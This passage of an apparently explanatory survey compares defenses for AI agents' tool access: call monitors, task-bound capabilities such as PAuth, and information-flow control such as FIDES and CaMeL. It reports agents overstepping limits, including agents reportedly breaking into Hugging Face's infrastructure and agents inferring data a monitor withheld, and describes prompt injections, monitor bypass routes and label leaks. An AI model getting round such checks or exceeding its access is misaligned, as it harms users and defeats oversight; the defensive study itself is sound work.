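AC4A relies on a file that maps parts of each page to resources. Sharma and Grossman wrote the Outlook file without Microsoft's help, so an operator can add these controls to a platform that offers nothing similar. But a page redesign can make the file out of date, which they consider AC4A's most serious practical limitation. Page elements that match no entry in the file stay visible, which is the reverse of default denial, so an outdated entry may expose data instead of blocking the agent's work. AC4A's permissions also cannot yet express a comparison such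 as "purchases under $200", which is a simple condition in Progent.

### Tying arguments to the user's request

An attacker may not need to make an agent call a different tool. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill, hostile text can leave the payment tool and the amount unchanged but substitute another account. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) presents a monitor for this case. Before the agent reads any outside data, a separate language model turns the user's request into a list of permitted calls. For each sensitive argument, the list either fixes an exact value from the request or names the earlier tool whose output must supply the value. It also sets how many times the agent may make each call.

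In one ToolFence example, a user authorizes a single payment of $100 to BillPay. ToolFence blocks a payment of $100 to Mallory because the recipient doesn't match, and it blocks a second payment to BillPay because the first used up the allowance. If the agent needs a call that isn't on the list of allowed calls, an isolated language model reviews the proposed call and may add it.

ToolFence reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 21.2% to zero for an agent running Qwen3-max, and completion of ordinary tasks fell by only 2 percentage points. Much of the protection came from the checks on arguments. In tests on ASB with Llama 3.3 70B, removing them raised attack success from 5.1% to 24.0%. Removing the review step barely changed attack success, but it reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%. In a timed sample, tasks took 1.63 times as long with ToolFence as with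 no defense.

ToolFence did much worse on AgentLAB, a benchmark of long attacks that spread their instructions over several records. It cut the attack success rate from 76.3% to 29.4%, which was still the lowest rate of any defense in the comparison. Li and colleagues explain that such an attack can make a harmful step look like a necessary part of the job, so the reviewing model may grant too much. In a separate test, every harmful call that passed the full set of checks came from one task, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as that of a new landlord. Checking where a value came from cannot catch this attack, because the deceived user supplied the number.

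### Routes around the monitor

Saltzer and Schroeder called the requirement to check every access complete mediation. Unlike the platform's own check, an operator's monitor can check only the traffic that someone has routed through it. AWS's AgentCore Gateway checks calls against Cedar policies, but only for tools behind the gateway. Progent can run as a proxy without changes to the agent, but it then misses tools built into the agent. To cover those, developers have to insert Progent into the agent's code. Millstone and colleagues point out that an agent may still be able to call a tool that has been hidden from its menu.

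Many rules that operators write have no monitor to enforce them. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study of the instruction files that developers give to agents, which found that between 84% and 96% of the security rules in those files had no matching control in the software that runs the agent.

The proxy makes complete mediation easier. If only the proxy holds the mail credential, an agent that reaches the mail service by another route has no authorization to use it. This works only if the operator keeps every usable credential away from the agent, including old tokens in configuration files. For coding agents, which can run arbitrary programs, Thakker recommends using the firewall to block all network access except to listed hosts, so that the restriction holds even if the agent gets around its own policy.

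Security guidance from September 2026 strongly supports using monitors. Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, wrote that "the model is never the control", according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*. They consider the most critical design pattern for agent security to be denying tool calls by default at the point where the agent makes them, and name Cedar and Open Policy Agent as ways to implement it. They also recommend sending high-impact actions to a person, however confident the agent is. Default denial works even when the model misbehaves, but only on calls that reach the check.

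### The broad credential behind the monitor

The monitor does not narrow the platform's grant. In the monthly report example, the proxy still holds a mail.full token, and anyone who takes over the proxy can read, delete and forward the firm's mail. AWS advises operators to assume that an agent can do anything its credentials allow, and it is sensible to assume the same of a monitor that fails.

Thakker told Help Net Security that a proxy concentrates an agent's authority instead of removing it. A proxy that attaches credentials to any request becomes a confused deputy, a program that others can trick into misusing its authority. Storing the credential on the agent's machine only moves the secret. Thakker recommends applying least privilege to the proxy too, with a separate identity for each agent and a list of permitted destinations.

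An operator therefore has good reason to combine a monitor with the smallest sufficient grant. The firm could grant mail.modify to the agent that reads and drafts, and have the monitor block deletion. If the monitor failed, the agent could delete mail but not send it. For the monthly report, however, the platform offers no sufficient permission narrower than mail.full, so every restriction on that task depends on the monitor.

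### What a monitor prevented and what it cost

Millstone and colleagues measured how much a monitor adds beyond written instructions. They gave agents 71 tasks on simulated copies of Jira and ServiceNow, two business systems, and ran 3,621 trials across several configurations and four language models. In the main comparison, every agent received six rules about handling data, and some also had a monitor that enforced the policy. A trial failed if protected data reached the agent, an exact protected value appeared in its answer, or a forbidden change took effect.

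With instructions alone, 57.6% of trials failed, compared with 0.2% when the monitor was present. The estimated reduction was smaller, at 41.2 percentage points, when each group of related tasks had equal weight. Instructions cut exact disclosures in final answers from 27.5% to 3.7%, but protected data still reached the agent in 52.1% of trials. Having another model review each answer did not help much, because by then the agent had already read the data or made the change.

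The monitor also reduced the share of requests that agents fulfilled, from 79.1% to 60.9%. Part of this fall was intended, since 12 of the 71 tasks asked for something that the policy refused or held for approval. The monitor raised the rate of permitted work completed without a leak from 22.0% to 58.9%. The researchers chose tasks on which the policy would usually intervene, and only five required no intervention, so the trial can't show how often a monitor would obstruct ordinary work.

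In the few remaining failures, the agent worked out a protected email address from a person's name and the company's usual address format. In another trial, an agent searched on a hidden email field and learned about its contents from the number of matches. The monitor withheld the field both times, but the agents could still infer protected information from what it let through.

### Who writes the policy

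The researchers in this trial wrote the monitor's policies for systems they had simulated themselves, an advantage that operators may lack. An operator has to learn what each tool's arguments mean and what its responses contain. Millstone and colleagues cite a survey in which only 234 of 1,856 tools on popular MCP servers declared the structure of their output. For the rest, someone has to write that description and keep it accurate for a monitor to filter individual fields reliably.

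Software can catch some mistakes in the policy itself. AWS gives the example of a rule that allows bulk discounts except on limited-edition goods. An administrator changes the exception so that it applies only to orders of more than 200 items. The extra condition makes the rule look stricter, but it now permits a discount on an order of 73 limited-edition items, which the old rule would have refused. Cedar's analysis tool reports that the new policy is more permissive. It also detects rules that contradict each other and rules that can never apply.

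No such tool can determine whether the administrator wanted to permit that discount. Millstone and colleagues accept that their monitor cannot fix a valid but mistaken policy, and they leave a person responsible for choosing the right one. If the accounting firm mistypes the client's address in its rule, the monitor will block messages to the client and allow every message to the mistyped address.

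## The case for authorizing the task itself

ToolFence ties an agent's calls to what the user asked for, but the platform behind it still receives only a token with broad scopes. Sharma and colleagues want the platform itself to authorize the task, because they consider a type of action the wrong unit for permissions. They also doubt that finer scopes would help, since amounts and recipients combine in too many ways and some values become known only during the task. The idea of attaching authority to one particular thing comes from work on operating systems that long predates AI agents.

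### Hardy's compiler

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a Tymshare directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file there, including the company's billing records. When one customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system allowed the compiler to overwrite the bills because it had permission to write in that directory.

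The compiler held authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and could not specify which one to use for a given file. Hardy considered making the compiler check file names, but customers sometimes had good reason to name files in other directories, and the list of sensitive files would keep changing. Tymshare then added a system call that let the compiler choose between its two authorities. Some programs soon needed more than two. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

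Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorizes its holder to use it. Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and each customer would give the compiler a capability for the debugging output. A customer with no right to change the billing file could not pass the compiler a capability for it. The Unix command `cat` works the same way when the shell gives it an open file instead of a name.

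### Agents as confused deputies

An agent that reads outside text while using its user's account resembles Hardy's compiler. The user supplies the authority, and a stranger's message or web page may supply the recipient or the account. Hossen (2026), in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, tested browser agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.5 in a signed-in session. Text on the pages they read steered them toward giving an outsider continuing access to the account or its data. With no defense, the unauthorized action went through in all 73 runs. With an added instruction that only the user's task could authorize such access, 7 of 10 attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 still succeeded.

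Hossen then had the service check each request against a list of what the user's task had named, fixed before the agent started. The agents still sent the unauthorized request in all 70 attack runs, and the service rejected it every time. The service accepted the request in all 73 runs where the task asked for it. In a further test, the page named a different account from the one in the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 requested access to the page's account in all five runs, so a check on only the outside party's name would have allowed those requests.

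In the experiment, the service received a correct list each time. A real service would have to identify when an agent was controlling the session and receive the user's task through a channel that web pages can't write to.

Software for building agents usually does not make this comparison unless a developer adds it. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited the public code of LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's agent toolkit. All three control which tools an agent can use, but none checks by default whether the values the agent puts in a call are authorized, so they allow a payment to an attacker's account if the account number has the right format.

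### Authority that can only shrink

In a capability system, a holder can derive a weaker capability to pass on, but never a stronger one. This property is called attenuation, and *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) treats it as the central lesson of the field. *Macaroons* (2014) applied it to cloud services, with credentials that carry "caveats" limiting when, where, by whom and for what purpose they can be used.

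Attenuation would let the accounting firm create a permission that its mail service never listed. If the service accepted credentials with caveats, the firm could take a credential for sending mail, add caveats that limited it to one address and made it expire in ten minutes, and give the result to the agent. But the service has to check the caveats, so the firm can't use them without its support.

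Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, give an exact rule for agents that hand work to other agents. A grant names the kinds of data L that its holder may carry, the operations O that it may perform and the destinations S that it may send to. The holder may pass on a second grant only if

L′ ⊆ L, O′ ⊆ O and S′ ⊆ S.

The new grant must also have a purpose that falls within the old one's, and it must permit fewer further delegations. A longer chain of delegation then carries only the authority common to all its links. *Vouchsafe* (Kuri, 2025) also requires this.

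This rule does not protect against access that the first grant already allowed. Tran-Truong and colleagues replayed 45 attacks against a grant limited to what each job needed, and none succeeded. When they added one outside destination to the grant for convenience, 30 of the attacks succeeded.

An operator can build its own capability layer in front of its tools. *AgentCap* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes one that issues a signed token for each approved call. In its sample banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment, and AgentCap refuses payments to recipients who appear only in untrusted text. In one run of each benchmark with GPT-5.4, no attack succeeded on AgentDojo or on InjecAgent, another benchmark of planted instructions.

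AgentCap also requires the agent to declare a purpose for each call. The language model supplies that purpose, and an attacker may be influencing the model, so the declaration can only restrict the agent to purposes that the policy's author approved beforehand. The sample policy doesn't tie the amount of a payment to what the user asked for, so an agent asked to pay Bob $100 could get a token and pay him $1,000.

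### How PAuth authorizes a payment

Sharma and colleagues' system, PAuth, treats the user's request itself as the authorization. In their main example, a user tells an agent to "pay a quarter of my Citi balance using my Chase account". No fixed scope can express this, because the amount depends on the balance at another bank.

The user signs the request so that the agent can't alter it, and both banks receive a copy along with descriptions of the available tools. Each bank's own language model translates the request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. The model receives no emails or web pages during this step, so an attacker can't use them to plant instructions. Ordinary software then checks the program's form. If the program is invalid, the model gets two more attempts, and if both fail, the bank authorizes no calls for that task.

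Each bank never runs the program. Instead, it extracts the parts that determine the calls it should receive, and discards the rest. Sharma and colleagues call the result a slice. Chase's slice is

`Chase.transfer(USER_ID, CITI_ID, Citi.getBalance(USER_ID)/4)`

This describes a transfer from the user to Citi, for a quarter of whatever balance Citi reports.

The agent now asks Citi for the balance. The call matches Citi's own slice, so Citi returns the balance, $400, in a signed "envelope" that also records which call produced it. The agent then asks Chase to transfer $100 to Citi and attaches the envelope. Chase verifies Citi's signature, calculates 400/4 = 100, and checks the recipient and the amount against the slice. Both match, so it accepts the transfer. If the agent had asked for $101, or for $100 to go to anyone else, Chase would have asked the user.

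Without the signature, a manipulated agent could tell Chase that the balance was $4,000 and pay $1,000. Slices can also contain conditions. If the user had said to pay only when the balance exceeded $1,000, Chase would have seen from the envelope that the condition was not met.

When Sharma and colleagues report that PAuth "blocked" a call, they mean that the server asked the user whether to approve it; PAuth never refuses a call outright.

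Each server receives the full text of the task, which OAuth doesn't require. Sharma and colleagues consider this unavoidable, since a server can't check an agent against a task it hasn't received. An accounting firm would have to decide whether to let its mail provider and its clients' banks read each other's part of an instruction.

### One hundred tasks and 634 altered calls

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on AuthBench, a benchmark they built from AgentDojo (another benchmark has the same name). It contains 100 ordinary tasks in banking, messaging, office work, travel and shopping, and 634 adversarial calls that change an amount or a recipient, use a tool the task doesn't need, or skip a condition. PAuth accepted all 100 tasks without prompting the user and blocked all 634 adversarial calls. Forty-four of the tasks needed at least three calls, so asking the user to confirm every call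 would have meant at least three prompts for each of those tasks. Translating a task cost between $0.002 and $0.038 on average, depending on the model and the type of task.

The perfect acceptance rate applies to requests that the researchers had rewritten to be complete. With AgentDojo's original wording, PAuth accepted 71 of the 100 and asked the user about the other 29. For example, the researchers added the payment amount, 1,200, to the request "check and update my rent payment for the next month". Other requests told the agent to follow instructions in a file, so the researchers copied the details from the file into the request.

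The 634 blocked calls are weaker evidence than they seem, because a server with a correct slice rejects any call that doesn't match it, regardless of who proposed the call or how they persuaded the agent. The uncertain step is translating the request into a slice. GPT-4.1 handled all 100 rewritten tasks, and two of the researchers inspected the slices and found no errors. Three other models made no mistakes on the subsets they received. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that most tasks were clear and self-contained, with all necessary tools available.

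Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, separated the agent's mistake from the service's response to it. Five small language models worked through 128 scenarios in which retrieved text told them to do something outside the task. Hagverdiyev submitted each request a model made, unchanged, under a broad credential and under credentials limited to the task. With the broad credential, between 8.9% and 37.8% of the models' decisions led to a harmful action. With the limited ones, none did, although the models had been misled just as often. The limits covered only the action and the resource, and Hagverdiyev supplied them for each scenario instead of deriving them from the user's words.

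### What the request has to contain

PAuth assumes that the user's request is unambiguous, that the user reviews it carefully before signing, and that each server's model translates it correctly. It also assumes that the user sees the true text and that Citi reports Citi balances truthfully.

Sharma and colleagues answer the objection that ordinary language is ambiguous by arguing that OAuth grants too much authority even when a request is as clear as their $100 transfer to Bob. They are right that ambiguity and excess authority are separate problems, but ambiguity causes more trouble under PAuth. OAuth lets the agent fill in the details of a vague request, whereas PAuth requires a prompt to the user, or the agent fills in the details first and asks the user to sign the longer version. If the missing account number comes from a forged invoice, the user's review is the only protection, as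 it was when ToolFence failed to catch a false landlord.

Sharma and colleagues expect most translation errors to be safe, because a wrong slice will usually block a legitimate call and prompt the user. An attacker would benefit only if the error happened to match the attacker's account number or amount. A more plausible danger is an honest agent that misreads the request the same way the server does, because its call would match the wrong slice and the user would not be prompted.

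Other researchers have found this translation difficult. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a gateway that turns each request into a short-lived certificate. If the request is to summarize this month's records, for example, the gateway hides the tool for exporting them. In 306 trials with language models, no unsafe action took effect, but the gateway accepted 9% to 27% of unsafe proposals, depending on the model, as drafts awaiting review. Stricter handling removed these drafts but substantially reduced the useful work completed. Zhu and Wang name the precision of the certificates as the main remaining problem.

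People also refer to things indirectly. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send a summary to "my manager". The agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory. A check on where the address came from let through all 50 attacks of this kind, because the directory is a trusted source. Requiring the address or other value to appear word for word in the request stopped all 50, but also rejected 16 of 50 legitimate tasks, which had used a name such as "my manager". The paper's own system, IntentFlow, stopped the attacks and allowed all the legitimate tasks, but it relied on a directory of such names that the researchers had compiled by hand and on correct statements of what each user wanted.

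Even so, checking arguments made a large difference. In Ameur and colleagues' main test of 200 attacks, IntentFlow stopped 176, while checking that the type of action fitted the request stopped none.

### Rich Authorization Requests

OAuth already has an extension that lets users approve specific values. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, 2023) lets a program request authorization for a particular transaction, such as a payment of €123.50 to Merchant A, with the merchant's account number. The user sees these details and consents. The authorization server then issues a token for that payment, and the bank enforces the limits.

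Vivek Vuppala, a developer of AI products for companies, recommends the extension in Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*. In Vuppala's example, an employee asks an agent to get her access to a dashboard. She confirms a single request for viewing access to that dashboard, and the authority expires if the agent doesn't use it. A different dashboard would need a new confirmation. Vuppala warns that the record of her consent is worthless if the agent can press the approval button itself, as Hossen's agents did. For riskier requests, the system should require something the agent can't produce, such as a passkey tap.

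Sharma and colleagues object that, for a task with several steps, the extension amounts to confirming every call. This somewhat overstates the burden, because the user can approve several payments in one request. But the request has to state the value of each payment. To pay a quarter of the Citi balance, an agent would need one approval to read the balance and then another to pay $100, whereas PAuth needs only the original sentence.

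The extension also leaves an operator bound by the platform's choices. The authorization server defines the types of detailed request and their fields, and must reject any type it doesn't recognize. Zehavi (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, a draft for the IETF, notes that programs still depend on separate arrangements to learn what a server accepts, and proposes a way for them to look it up. If the accounting firm's mail provider has defined no type for "one message to this address", the firm can't request that permission.

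### Using the scheme without the platform

PAuth requires even more of a platform. The service has to run a language model, derive slices, sign the values it returns and check other services' signatures. The tool servers in Sharma and colleagues' tests could add all this as middleware without changing the tools, but the accounting firm can't install middleware at its mail provider.

Sharma and colleagues reply that only highly sensitive sites need to adopt PAuth directly. For other sites, an organization can run a trusted proxy that performs PAuth's checks, holds the OAuth tokens and turns each authorized call into an ordinary OAuth request, so the website doesn't have to change. They accept that security then depends on the proxy's integrity and no longer extends all the way to the service. Their experiments did not test this arrangement.

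Such a proxy is a monitor like those in the previous section, so it must also cover every route, and it still relies on a broad token. But the firm no longer has to write rules for each task, because the user's request supplies the recipient, the amount and the conditions.

That is also a drawback for an operator that wants to restrict its own staff. The firm forbids its agent to send mail, but under PAuth a clerk who asks the agent to send a message has thereby authorized it. Sharma and colleagues regard standing limits as a separate matter, which they call access control. A company might cap payments at $500, and an agent that a user told to pay $100 should still not be able to pay $499. The firm therefore needs both kinds of check. If E(t) is the set of calls that a task t implies, the agent should be able to make only the calls in

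C(F) ∩ P ∩ E(t),

where C(F) is again what the platform's grant allows and P is what the firm's own policy allows. Zhu and Wang build this in by letting a request narrow the organization's policy but never widen it. With PAuth, the firm would have to make sure that a clerk's approval of a blocked call couldn't override P.

A second check, on the user's own rights, is necessary. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes an employee who asks an agent to show everyone's salaries. The employee has no right to see them, but the agent can read the personnel database. Although the agent's call would match the request exactly, the agent would still be a confused deputy.

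### Text that nobody can specify in advance

The firm's agent mainly drafts replies, and a clerk's request for a reply to a client can't determine every argument, because the clerk doesn't know what words the agent will choose. PAuth represents anything a language model will produce during the task with a placeholder that matches no actual value, so a mail service that followed this rule would ask the clerk about every draft.

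IntentFlow, by contrast, lets the agent fill in subjects, descriptions and file contents from the material it has read. In Ameur and colleagues' main test, the only attacks that succeeded were 24 of the 32 on these content fields. None of the 134 attacks on recipients, file paths and similar arguments succeeded.

Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that capabilities alone cannot close this gap. A check that depends on who is acting, the purpose, the operation and the destination, but not on the message's content or length, must give the same result for a harmless message and for one that contains a secret. If outsiders can read what arrives at a permitted destination, the agent can disclose anything it knows by sending it there.

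## The case for restricting where information can go

The accounting firm's agent reads every client's mail and writes to every client, so it could put one client's income in a reply to another while making only permitted calls. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes access control as a gate that only allows or denies each use of a resource, and recommends adding information-flow control, which tracks data after the agent has read it.

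### Lampson's confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. A tax program, for example, has to see the customer's income. The customer can deny it access to everything else, but it might still pass the income to the program's owner. Such a leak usually leaves no sign, whereas a mistake in the tax calculation at least leaves the wrong answer as evidence.

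Lampson listed the ways he could think of for a service to leak data to its owner. The service might store the data until the owner next calls it, write the data to a file in the owner's directory, or send the owner a message. It might also hide the data in the bill, since the owner has to receive a copy. If the service can choose the last two digits of the price, each bill can carry any number from 0 to 99. Lampson thought a restricted form of bill could reduce this leak to a few bits or tens of bits. The service could also send data by varying its load on the computer while another program measures the slowdown.

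Total isolation, which bars the service from calling any other program, would stop the leaks if the service also kept no memory between jobs. Lampson considered this rule quite impractical because even reading a file involves the operating system. He proposed a weaker rule, under which a confined program may call another program only if the customer trusts that program or confines it too. The customer has to trust the operating system, since nothing can confine it.

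Lampson proposed that the customer calculate the bill from published prices and that the service's owner be free to refuse the job. The service then could not influence the amount its owner saw. Similarly, the operating system would slow the service down or add needless disk activity until the computer's load matched what the customer had specified. This could be inefficient, so a customer who could tolerate some leakage might only limit how fast it occurred.

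Lampson used the term "covert channel" only for effects that nobody intended for communication, such as a program's effect on system load, and classed the bill for using the program as a legitimate channel. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) also counts a message hidden in the bill as covert, and argues that leaking one bit can sometimes do great harm.

The accounting firm's agent could leak data as Lampson's service could, even if its owner is honest, because any stranger whose email manipulates the agent can cause the leak. The draft reply can carry the data out, as the bill could in Lampson's example, because the firm has to send the reply and the agent chooses what it contains.

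### Sandboxes

A sandbox is an environment that contains only the files, programs and network connections an operator puts there. Hook's lecture slides *Confinement* (2007) group sandboxes with virtual machines, which imitate a whole computer, as forms of isolation. Both confine a program by removing its routes out. A coding agent with a copy of a private repository and no network connection can read all the code but has nowhere to send it, so its operator doesn't have to work out which files are secret. This works only if the isolation holds. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's agents exploited a vulnerability in 2026 to get into Hugging Face's infrastructure.

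An agent that answers mail needs some way to send information out. The firm could start a new sandbox for each client, containing only that client's messages, and have the agent write a draft there. Ordinary software would then address the draft to that client, so the agent couldn't choose the recipient. The draft couldn't reveal another client's affairs, because the agent would never have seen them. The firm would have to discard each sandbox afterwards to meet Lampson's condition that the program keep no memory. This arrangement fails when a reply needs information from two clients.

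### Labels and a message traced through an agent

Denning, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), left the routes open and restricted what could travel along them. Under Denning's model, every piece of data has a label, and A → B means that information labeled A may flow to a place labeled B. Anything computed from data labeled A and B gets the label A ⊕ B, the lowest label to which both may flow. With a few reasonable assumptions, the labels form a lattice, an ordering in which every pair has such a lowest common label. A program may write a value computed from several inputs to a place labeled B only if

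A₁ ⊕ A₂ ⊕ … ⊕ Aₙ → B.

If information may flow from A to B and from B to C, it may also flow from A to C, so a series of individually permitted steps can't produce a forbidden flow.

The simplest useful lattice has two labels, L for public and H for confidential. Information may flow from L to H but not from H to L, and combining the two gives H (L ⊕ H = H). Suppose a client, Ada, emails her income to the accounting firm, which labels the message H. The agent's context, the text its language model is working from, starts with the label L.

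1. The agent reads the firm's opening hours from its public website. The context stays at L.
2. The agent reads Ada's message, and the context rises to L ⊕ H = H.
3. The agent writes a note about Ada's income. The model may have drawn on anything in its context, so the note gets the label H.
4. The agent saves the note in the firm's client records, which are also H. The control allows this.
5. The agent tries to post the note on the public website. The control refuses, because H may not flow to L.
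6. The agent tries to email the opening hours to a stranger. The control refuses again, although the message contains nothing secret.

Two labels are also too few for this firm. Ada's mailbox is outside the firm, so labeling every outside address L would block replies to her. A richer lattice uses sets of permitted readers as labels. Ada's message might have the label {Ada, staff}, and a message from another client, Ben, might have the label {Ben, staff}. Anything that combines the two messages may go only to people in both sets, so an agent that has read both can write only to staff.

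Denning pointed out that labels relax Lampson's rule against memory, since a service can safely keep whatever isn't confidential. But labels have to follow decisions as well as copies. Denning discussed a short program by Fenton, in which `a` is secret and the other variables start out public:

`b := false; c := false; if not a then c := true; if not c then b := true`

If `a` is true, the program skips the first assignment, so `c` stays false and public, and `b` becomes true. If `a` is false, `c` becomes true and gets the secret label, but the program then skips the second assignment and `b` stays false. Either way, `b` ends up equal to `a` but still has a public label. A system that updates labels only when an assignment runs misses this leak. Denning's remedy was to analyze the program beforehand and update the labels for branches it might skip.

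### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined the goal by what people can observe, without tracking labels. In their model, users give a system commands and see its outputs. Let w be any sequence of commands, let out(w, u) be what user u sees afterwards, and let p(w) be the same sequence with every command from a group G removed. G does not interfere with another group G′ if

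out(w, u) = out(p(w), u) for every w and every user u in G′.

In other words, the second group sees exactly what it would have seen if the first had done nothing. Fenton's program fails this test whenever an outsider can see `b`, and Lampson's bill fails it if the amount depends on the customer's data. The definition compares two possible runs, so a monitor that observes only one run cannot enforce it exactly.

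Noninterference is also stricter than most businesses want. If the firm's agent sends a supplier a payment notice only after a client privately approves an invoice, the supplier learns of the approval, which noninterference forbids. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* that enforcing noninterference on their agents would essentially forbid any call with public effects after a call that might read secrets.

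### Can capabilities confine a program?

Goguen and Meseguer noted that when users pass capabilities to one another, it can be hard to determine whether anyone could break the security policy. Boebert argued in 1984 that an unmodified capability machine could not stop secrets from flowing to lower security levels.

In Boebert's argument, a high program handles secrets that a low program must not learn. The high program may read a low area of memory but not write to it. The low program holds a capability to read and write that area, and it stores a copy of the capability there. The high program reads the capability from that area and uses it to write a secret there, which the low program then reads. The machine checks whether the high program holds a valid capability, but not whether that program should have received it.

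Miller, Yee and Shapiro replied in 2003 that the attack assumes a program can load a capability from anywhere it can read data. Many capability systems keep capabilities and data apart. If the low area can hold only data, the low program cannot put a capability there, so the high program can read the area without gaining the ability to write to it.

Shapiro and Weber had already proved in 2000 that a confinement mechanism works in a formal model of EROS, an operating system built on capabilities. Before EROS starts a confined program, a trusted component checks that none of the capabilities the program will receive lets it send information out, except through channels the customer has approved. EROS also has "weak" capabilities, and any capability that a program fetches through one becomes read-only and weak itself. This blocks Boebert's attack even where memory holds capabilities. The proof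 does not cover covert channels such as the computer's load.

The reply to Boebert is convincing for systems like EROS, but it doesn't carry over directly to web services. A bearer token is a string of text, so a stranger can put one in an email. If an agent can read the email and make web requests of its own choosing, it can use the token to write to the stranger's account. The operator can restore the separation between credentials and ordinary data by letting only a proxy attach credentials to requests.

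### How FIDES hides data from the planner

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, which labels the data handled by an agent driven by a language model. Each item has a confidentiality label that lists who may read it and an integrity label that marks it as trusted or untrusted. An email from a stranger, for example, is untrusted. Before each tool call, FIDES checks the labels against a policy. A call with serious consequences may go ahead only if nothing untrusted influenced it, and a message may go only to people allowed to read everything that went into it. The policy can be looser for some of a call's arguments. For instance, it can require a trusted recipient but allow untrusted text in the message.

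If the model read each result, one email from a stranger would make its whole context untrusted and block most later actions. FIDES therefore puts data that would change the context's label into a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to a tool without seeing its contents.

Sometimes the agent needs information from a message to choose its next step. In one example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks the agent to read the latest three emails and create a calendar event if one of them asks for a meeting. FIDES stores the emails in a variable. A second language model, which has no access to tools, reads them and can answer only true or false when asked whether they contain a meeting request. The main model receives only that answer. If it is true, the second model extracts the date, time and participants into another variable, which the main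 model passes to the calendar tool. A hostile email could cause a false appointment, but it couldn't give the main model new instructions.

The policy has to make an exception for this one untrusted bit. FIDES also allows some leaks of secret data, because Costa and colleagues aimed for explicit secrecy, a weaker property than noninterference. Explicit secrecy prevents an agent from copying secret data into a public place, but an observer can still learn something from which tools the agent calls.

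With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent, 21 against FIDES without policy checks, and none against FIDES with them. Adding labels and policy checks to the basic agent also stopped every attack, so the benefit of FIDES is in how much work the agent can still do. The table gives the share of ordinary tasks each version completed when not under attack.

| Tasks | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
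|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four groups, the checks cut the basic agent's completion rate from 84% to 42%, and FIDES recovered only 8 of the lost 42 percentage points. Some of the loss was deliberate, because many banking tasks told the agent to follow instructions in a file, which a policy against untrusted instructions should block. Other failures came from GPT-4o confusing variable names. FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with o1, a later OpenAI model, compared with 41% with GPT-4o.

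The firm could use FIDES without its mail provider's help, because software wrapped around each tool assigns the labels, but someone still has to choose them. Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every field that any of the benchmark's attacks used, so none of those attacks could arrive through a field labeled trusted. An accounting firm has no list of the fields attackers will use, so it would have to distrust nearly everything that outsiders can write.

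### How CaMeL plans before reading

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, separates planning from reading more strictly. One language model sees the user's request and writes a short program before the agent reads any outside data (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. When the program needs to make sense of text, it calls a second model that has no tools.

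In one of Nikolaou and colleagues' examples, the program reads the messages in a channel, has the second model find Bob's email address in them, and sends "Meeting at 3pm" to that address. A hostile message cannot add a step to the program, but it can make the second model return the attacker's address. CaMeL therefore tags every value with its sources and permitted readers, and checks the tags against a policy before each call. A policy could refuse any recipient whose address came from an untrusted message. CaMeL's developers call the tags capabilities, but unlike Hardy's capabilities, the tags describe data and do not grant access.

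Outside data can determine which branch of a CaMeL program runs but can't add new branches. This makes CaMeL a poor fit for a request such as "do whatever Alice's email asks", where the agent can't plan the steps until it has read the email.

Reports differ on how much CaMeL's flow control reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a run with an adapted version in which none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. Progent, a monitor, completed 59 of the same tasks, about twice as many, but let through at least 20 attacks.

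CaMeL's policies account for much of the drop in the tasks it completes. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that turning the policies on halves the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks that CaMeL completes. Yet in the Slack tests in *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), CaMeL resisted all 105 attacks with the policies off. Separating planning from reading was enough to stop those attacks, so the tests can't show how much the policies add against an attacker who changes only a value, such as Bob's address.

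### Leaks in the tracking and later repairs

Garby and colleagues found Fenton's old leak in CaMeL. They describe a program that tests whether a bank balance exceeds some amount, then uses skipped assignments to copy the answer into a variable that still has a public label. CaMeL would block an email that depends directly on the secret test, but it allows one that depends on the mislabeled variable.

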